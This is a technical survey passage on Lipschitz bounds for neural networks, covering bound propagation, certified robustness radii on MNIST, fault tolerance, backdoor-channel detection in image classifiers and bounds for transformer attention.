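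Suppose L_1 is a Lipschitz bound for the first part of the network on a ball of radius r around a given input. The product rule then applies if the second part's bound holds on a ball of radius βL_1r around the activations at that input.

### Local bounds from bound propagation

Most other local methods bound the network's derivatives directly. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this with linear bound propagation, a technique from neural network verification. The technique encloses each activation function between two straight lines over the neuron's range. Substituting these lines backwards through the layers gives linear functions of the input that bound each pre-activation from above and below.

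Shi and colleagues extend the procedure from the network's values to its Jacobian. Because ReLU has no derivative at zero, they use the Clarke Jacobian, which allows any slope from 0 to 1 there. Starting from J_N = W_N, they work backwards with

```
J_i = J_(i+1) D_i W_i,
```

where D_i contains the slopes of layer i. They treat this calculation as a second network attached to the first and propagate linear bounds through both. To tighten the result, they can split an undecided neuron into an on case and an off case, bound each case and keep the larger bound. Their method generalizes RecurJac, an earlier algorithm that uses looser intervals for some of these steps.

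They measure changes in the input and output by the largest absolute entry, the ℓ∞ norm, and their region is a cube around the center. The corresponding norm of the Jacobian is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. On tiny networks, their bounds were comparable to those of exact integer programming, and the method scaled to convolutional networks that earlier local methods couldn't handle. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) uses the same norm and region, and describes the method as nearly as tight as integer programming.

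A bound L in the largest-entry norm can't be compared directly with a Euclidean one. With n inputs and m outputs, it implies a Euclidean bound of √m·L, while a Euclidean bound L implies a largest-entry bound of √n·L. For the sum of 784 pixels, the exact constant is 28 in the Euclidean norm and 784 in the largest-entry norm. The regions also differ, because a cube that extends a distance ε from its center along each axis fits into a Euclidean ball only if the ball's radius is at least √n·ε. Xu and Sivaranjani don't include bound propagation in their experiments, so their results don't show which approach gives tighter bounds.

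Several newer methods also bound derivatives over a region. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds each entry of the gradient separately over a convex region, using linear bounds on the derivative of the activation function. These bounds don't depend on a choice of norm. To get a Euclidean bound from them, one can take the spectral norm of the matrix containing the largest absolute value of each entry, as in the section on chosen neurons. In *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026) use interval arithmetic on boxes of inputs and measure matrices by the largest row sum. They tighten their bounds by repeatedly subdividing the boxes, and prove that the gap between their upper and lower bounds on the integrals they compute shrinks geometrically.

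| Source | Region | How it measures change |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Sivaranjani | Euclidean ball | Euclidean norm |
| Shi and colleagues | cube | largest entry |
| *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* | cube | largest entry |
| *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* | convex region | each derivative separately |
| Gründler and colleagues | box | largest row sum |

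The backward calculations also produce partial bounds. In Shi and colleagues, J_i is the derivative of the output with respect to the activations of layer i−1. Gründler and colleagues call the sub-network from a hidden layer to the output a tail network. But derivative bounds that hold for inputs in a region cover only tiny changes around the activations those inputs produce. They don't cover larger changes made to the activations by hand. By themselves, they also don't bound how much the output differs between two activation vectors that inputs produce, because the straight line between those vectors may pass through activations that no input produces, where the derivative can be larger. The matrix test avoids this second problem because its slope constraints apply directly to differences.

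Bound propagation can also improve the ranges in ECLipsE-Gen-Local. Each range is the center value plus or minus a Lipschitz bound times the radius. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) uses the same kind of range in the largest-entry norm and calls the approach conservative. One weakness is that the range is always symmetric about the center value. If v = ReLU(x), the center is x = 0.1 and the radius is 1, the range is −0.9 to 1.1, although v is never negative. Based on this range, a ReLU applied to v could have slope 0 or 1. Linear bound propagation can use zero as the lower line and find that v ≥ 0, which fixes the next slope at 1. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, bound propagation can also start from a Euclidean ball, so both methods can compute ranges for the same region and the matrix test can use their overlap.

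## Using sub-network bounds in robustness certification

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a classifier's scores can change for a given change in its input. Whether the classifier's answer can change also depends on how far the highest score is ahead of the others. Xu and Sivaranjani combine the bound with this lead to certify digit classifiers, using bounds that start at the input. They also propose uses for bounds on parts of a network, but don't test those uses.

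### From a score gap to a certified radius

Let m be the gap between the two highest scores at input x, and let L be a bound for the whole vector of scores. As the section on chosen neurons showed, the difference between two scores then changes by at most √2·L times the input change. Another class can catch up only if this change reaches m, so no input change shorter than

```
r = m / (√2·L)
```

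can alter the answer. With a gap of 3 and L = 20, for example, r is about 0.106. Xu and Sivaranjani credit this certificate to Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018).

If L is a local bound for inputs within ε of x, the certified radius is the smaller of ε and m/(√2·L), where m is the gap between the top two scores at x. The limit of ε is needed because L may not hold farther from x. For example, suppose a network has two scores, a constant 1 and 2·ReLU(x − 1). At x = 0 the gap is 1. For inputs within 0.5 of zero the ReLU is off, so neither score changes, L is 0 and the certified radius is 0.5. Without the limit, the formula would certify any change, although the second score overtakes the first at x = 1.5.

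A larger region raises this limit but usually also raises L, so Xu and Sivaranjani try eight radii from 1/2 to 1/256 and keep the best result for each image.

### Tests on handwritten digits

The experiments use two networks trained on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Both networks have three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons and reach at least 98% accuracy on the test images. One was trained normally and the other with Jacobian regularization, which penalizes large derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs.

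To measure robustness, they attacked every test image with projected gradient descent. This attack takes 40 small steps in directions that increase the classifier's error, moving the image back inside the permitted radius whenever a step takes it outside. They also computed local bounds around 20 images with the Fast variant of their method, which uses one multiplier per layer. The table shows the mean of these 20 bounds and the share of test images on which the attack succeeded.

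| Radius | Bound, ordinary training | Bound, regularized | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/4 | 78.7 | 59.8 | 4.60% | 2.70% |
| 1/8 | 78.6 | 58.3 | 2.94% | 2.26% |
| 1/16 | 71.7 | 55.5 | 2.48% | 1.97% |
| 1/32 | 56.8 | 49.8 | 2.11% | 1.94% |
| 1/64 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 2.04% | 1.90% |
| 1/128 | 25.9 | 17.2 | 1.99% | 1.88% |
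| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

The success rates level off just below 2%, about the share of images that a network with 98% accuracy misclassifies without any attack. The rates probably include those errors, although the paper defines the success rate as the share of images whose classification changes.

The regularized network has the smaller bound and the lower attack success rate at every radius. Xu and Sivaranjani conclude that their bounds reflect robustness, but two networks are little evidence for this, and a larger difference in the bounds doesn't come with a larger difference in success rates. At radius 1/256, the bounds differ by a factor of 2.4 while the success rates are almost equal. At radius 1/2, the bounds differ by a factor of only 1.3, but the attack succeeds more than twice as often on the ordinarily trained network. Success also depends on the gaps between the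 scores, which a Lipschitz bound doesn't include.

The table also shows that the code cannot be using the paper's incorrect ELU slope formulas, which would give the same bound at every radius.

For the regularized network, the norm product of 236.4 gives a mean certified radius of 0.0020. The best local bound for each image gives a mean of 0.0122, which is 6.14 times as large. Most of this gain comes from the matrix test, not from local information. At radius 1/2, all 20 images have the same bound of 59.96, as one would expect from a global bound. Replacing 236.4 with 59.96 makes every certified radius 3.94 times as large, and the smaller regions contribute a further factor of 1.56.

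Images with small score gaps gain the most from small regions. One of the 20 images has a gap of only about 0.014, and its certified radius grows by a factor of 32. For eight images, the size of the region limits the final certified radius. For the first image in the list, the bound at radius 1/64 would certify a change of 0.0197, but the region allows only 0.0156. At radius 1/32, the bound is larger and certifies only 0.0145. Trying radii between these two would probably give a better certificate.

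All these radii are small. The mean certified radius, 0.0122, is the length of a change to a single pixel of about 3 of 255 gray levels. Changing all 784 pixels by one gray level has length 0.11, nine times the mean certified radius. Attacks with a radius of 1/2, 41 times the mean certified radius, left more than 95% of the test images correctly classified. A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is safe, but the difference suggests that the true safe distances are often much larger than the certified ones.

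### Certifying in two stages

Sub-network bounds can be used to certify a classifier in two stages. The first bounds how far the activations z_p at layer p can move, and the second shows that a move of that size doesn't change the predicted class. Let L_1 be a Lipschitz bound for the map from the input to the pre-activations v_p, and let β be the steepest slope of the activation function. An input change of length r then changes z_p by at most βL_1r. If the predicted class stays the same for every change in z_p of length up to ρ, it also stays the same for every input change of length r with βL_1r ≤ ρ.

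With a global bound L_2 for the remaining layers, the margin formula gives ρ = m/(√2·L_2). The largest certified r is then

```
r = m / (√2·β·L_1·L_2),
```

which is exactly what the product rule gives for the whole network. So with global scalar bounds, the two stages certify no more than the product rule does. They certify less than an uncut test if the cut loosens the bound, as it did by a factor of about 1.5 in the random networks discussed earlier.

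The advantage is that an engineer can reuse results after retraining part of the network. If only the layers after p are retrained, L_1 and the messenger matrix M_p remain valid, and only the second part needs a new test. M_p preserves more information than L_1, but the multipliers that ECLipsE computed for layer p suit the old next layer, so it is better to store M_(p−1) and repeat the step for layer p with the new weights. If only the earlier layers are retrained, a global L_2 remains valid. In either case, the gap m changes, and the engineer has to run the network again to compute it.

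The second stage can also use tighter slopes, because it only has to cover a small region around z_p. Suppose z = tanh(x) and the gap between two scores is ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). At x = 1 the gap is 0.762. As before, the global matrix test gives the gap a bound of 2 as a function of z, which certifies changes in x of up to 0.381. But the first stage shows that an input change below 0.762 cannot make z negative. For positive z the bound is 1, so the certified radius doubles to 0.762, compared with a true distance of 1.

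ECLipsE-Gen-Local narrows the same slopes when it runs on the whole network, so this improves on a global L_2 but not on a local test without the cut. The advantage of cutting the network is that each part can use a different method. The second stage needs only a radius ρ that the remaining layers tolerate, which can come from an exact method that would be too slow for the whole network.

### Classifiers with several exits

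An early-exit classifier has extra output layers at some of its hidden layers, so that easy inputs can skip the rest of the network. Xu and Sivaranjani suggest using bounds on consecutive layers for such networks. If the exit after layer p has the weight matrix E_p, the bound from the input to that exit is

```
√( largest eigenvalue of E_p M_p⁻¹ E_pᵀ ).
```

One pass through the main network produces all the messenger matrices, so each exit needs only one more eigenvalue calculation. Choosing layer p's multipliers again, with E_p as the next weight matrix, can tighten the bound at that exit.

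In an early-exit network, a small change to the input may send it to a different exit, so a bound for the exit that the original input uses isn't enough to certify the answer. If all the exits give the same answer at x, that answer can't change within the smallest of their certified radii, whichever exit the changed input takes.

Another approach is to prove that the input keeps leaving at the same exit. Many classifiers convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and Luo and colleagues show that its exact Lipschitz constant is 1/2. Suppose an input leaves at the first exit if the highest probability there is at least 0.7. At x it is 0.9, and that exit's scores have a Lipschitz bound of 10. The probability then changes by at most 5 times the input change, so it stays at or above 0.7 for input changes of up to 0.04, and the input still leaves at the first exit with the same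 answer. If the last exit has a gap of 3 and a bound of 60, its certified radius is only 0.035, so following the exit rule certifies a slightly larger change.

### Encoders, shared layers and physical outputs

Xu and Sivaranjani name three more applications, which their experiments don't cover either. The first is an encoder-decoder network, where an encoder compresses the input into a short code and a decoder reconstructs the data from it. Certifying the whole network requires a bound from input to output, but a separate bound for the decoder helps when the code changes, for example because a program rounds it to fewer digits. If a code has 32 numbers and rounding changes each by at most 1/256, the code changes by a length of at most √32/256, or about 0.022. If the decoder has a bound of 10, its output then changes by at most about 0.22. Rounding can create codes that no input produces,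 but a global bound covers those too.

Networks with several tasks often share their early layers and have separate final layers for each task. A safety certificate for one task needs a bound from the input to that task's outputs. All the tasks can use the same messenger matrix at the end of the shared layers, and each then continues with its own weights. Retraining the final layers for one task doesn't affect the bounds for the others. Xu and Sivaranjani cite cross-stitch networks as an example, but these mix the activations of several task networks at different depths. For these, one can place the task networks' layers side by side, treat them as a single wide network and choose one task's outputs as the output set J.

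If the outputs are different physical quantities, each needs its own bound. The Euclidean length of an output that contains voltages and power flows adds squared volts to squared watts, so a bound on it has little meaning. For output j, the bound is the square root of the j-th diagonal entry of

```
W_N M_(N−1)⁻¹ W_Nᵀ.
```

The local method already performs this calculation for hidden neurons, so one pass bounds every output separately. Xu and Sivaranjani report no results for separate outputs. The inputs can also have different units. Multiplying each column of W_1 by the largest error expected in the corresponding input makes them comparable.

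### Faults inside the network

Bounds that start at a hidden layer also apply to broken neurons, rounding errors and deliberate edits. Let e_p be the error that such causes add to the activations of layer p, and let G_p be a global bound for the map from z_p to the output, with G_0 for the whole network. Adding the errors one layer at a time, from the first layer to the last, changes the output by at most G_p·‖e_p‖ at each step. Combined with an input change of length r, the classifier keeps its answer if

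```
G_0·r + G_1·‖e_1‖ + … + G_(N−1)·‖e_(N−1)‖ < m/√2.
```

The bounds have to be global because earlier errors may have moved the activations outside the region where a local bound holds. If the errors affect only certain neurons in a layer, a bound for those neurons can replace G_p. If rounding changes each of n neurons by at most λ, ‖e_p‖ is at most √n·λ.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, derived an earlier bound of this kind from the weights alone. They distinguish crashed neurons, which send zero, from Byzantine neurons, which may send any value between −C and C. For a network with one output, let n_k be the number of neurons in layer k, f_k the number that fail, and w_k the largest absolute weight in W_k. Their bound on the change in the output is

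```
C · Σ f_l · w_N · ∏ β·(n_k − f_k)·w_k,
```

where the sum runs over the hidden layers l and the product over the hidden layers k after l. If a network approximates a function to within ε′ and its users can accept an error of ε, it tolerates any failures for which this bound is at most ε − ε′. With one hidden layer, the number of crashed neurons can be up to (ε − ε′)/w_2. For ε = 0.1, ε′ = 0.04 and w_2 = 0.02, the network tolerates three crashes.

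The bound is too small for Byzantine neurons. Suppose a single hidden neuron has an output weight of 1 and should send 0.9, but sends −1 instead. With C = 1, the formula gives a maximum output change of 1, but the output changes by 1.9. The proof uses the size of the faulty value instead of its distance from the correct value. The activation function in the paper has values between 0 and 1, so replacing C with C + 1 fixes the formula. The result for crashed neurons is correct, because a neuron that drops to zero changes by at most 1.

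Even the corrected formula can be much looser than the matrix test, because it ignores signs and treats every weight as if it were the largest in its layer. For example, suppose one neuron in the first hidden layer is off by 1. The second hidden layer has 100 neurons with slopes between 0 and 1, and all the weights into and out of it are 0.1 or −0.1. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's reasoning gives a bound of 100 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 1. If the product of the weights is positive along half of the 100 paths to the output and negative along the other half, the matrix test gives 0.5, because the two halves change the output in opposite directions.

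However, their formula covers every choice of failing neurons at once and needs no optimization. To get the same coverage from sub-network bounds, one can bound the effect of each neuron in a layer separately, which takes one run per neuron, and add up the largest f_l of these bounds.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also apply their formula to networks that save memory by computing with fewer digits, using a separate error limit for each layer. A follow-up, *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017), examines average cases as well as the worst case. It reports that the output error grows polynomially with the steepest slope of the activation function and in proportion to the product of the layers' average absolute weights.

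Rounding errors in the program that computes a certificate can also make the certificate invalid. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier for fully connected ReLU networks with a formal proof that covers its code, which rules out unsound certificates caused by rounding in the certifier. A strict guarantee from the matrix test likewise requires an eigenvalue check that allows for rounding.

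### Searching for backdoors

Bounds from the input to single hidden neurons can also help to find signs of tampering. An attacker can plant a backdoor by training an image classifier to give a chosen answer whenever the image contains a trigger, such as a small patch. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, look for the parts of a convolutional network that react to the trigger. Each filter in a layer produces one channel, and for channel k of layer l they use the bound

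```
‖w_k‖ · ‖W_(l−1)‖ · … · ‖W_1‖,
```

where w_k contains the filter's weights. They remove every channel whose bound exceeds the layer's average by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. Within a layer, all the channels share every factor except ‖w_k‖. The method therefore compares only the sizes of the filters, and the earlier layers have no effect on the result.

This comparison worked well against seven known attacks on ResNet-18, an image classifier. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it cut the attacks' average success rate from 98.72% to 2.81%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. On the larger Tiny ImageNet dataset, it cut the success rate from 97.47% to 1.89%. The method needs no images and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. It needs a suitable threshold, which was 3 standard deviations for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet. For VGG-16, another image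 classifier, the best value was about 9.

These results don't certify that a network is free of backdoors. Zheng and colleagues approximate the norms of the convolutions, and a channel with a large bound may be harmless. An attacker who can edit the weights could also hide a channel by lowering its bound. In a plain ReLU network, the rescaling from the first section, applied to the channel's bias as well, can divide ‖w_k‖ by any positive c without changing the output.

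Multiplying the bound from the input to the channel by the bound from the channel to the output gives a measure that this rescaling trick doesn't affect, because the trick divides the first bound by c and multiplies the second by c. Adversarial neuron pruning, one of the methods Zheng and colleagues compare against, measures something close to the second bound, the sensitivity of the output to changes in a channel. It needs some clean images, and on CIFAR-10 it left an average attack success rate of 18.23%.

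### Larger networks and transformers

The networks in Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments are small and fully connected. The largest has only five inputs and 69 hidden layers of 120 neurons each (8,280 in total). Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work, though GLipSDP already handles both.

Transformers are harder to bound because of attention, the operation that lets each position in a text use information from the others. Standard attention compares positions by multiplying their activations, turns the results into weights with softmax and uses these weights to average the activations. The slope constraints in the matrix test describe functions of one number, so they don't cover a product of two changing signals. Standard attention also has no global Lipschitz bound.

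Three positions with one number each are enough to show why. Let the numbers be x, a and −a, and let the first position give each number y a weight proportional to exp(x·y). At x = 0 all the weights are equal, and the derivative of the first position's output with respect to x is

```
(1 + 2a²) / 3.
```

This is 67 for a = 10 and about 6,667 for a = 100, so no single number can bound it for all inputs. A small change in x has a large effect because it shifts weight between numbers that are far apart.

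Attention does have a Lipschitz bound on a bounded set of inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) cites one for inputs in a ball and argues that the restriction matters little in practice because the set of possible inputs is finite. But a finite set can still contain large activations, and in the example above the derivative grows with the square of a. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives local bounds for separate attention blocks from their Jacobians.

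*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) bounds a whole transformer block by block. Its attention divides the products by the number of entries they sum over, and not by the square root of that number as is usual. The bound for this operation is

```
max( 1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖) ),
```

where q and k are the vectors that attention compares and v contains the values that it averages. If all of these have norm 1, the bound is 1. The paper uses a root-mean-square norm, so one has to convert its bounds before combining them with Euclidean ones.

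Sub-network bounds could contribute to such a calculation. A transformer also contains small feedforward networks, which the matrix test can bound, while a local bound covers each attention block. Using the local bound requires showing that the earlier layers keep the activations inside its region. The bounds combine through the product rule and a sum rule for residual connections. If the network before a residual connection has bound L and the block has bound B, the bound after the connection is L·(1 + B). Even when every block has a bound of 1, each plain residual connection doubles the overall bound, so 24 of them give a bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million.
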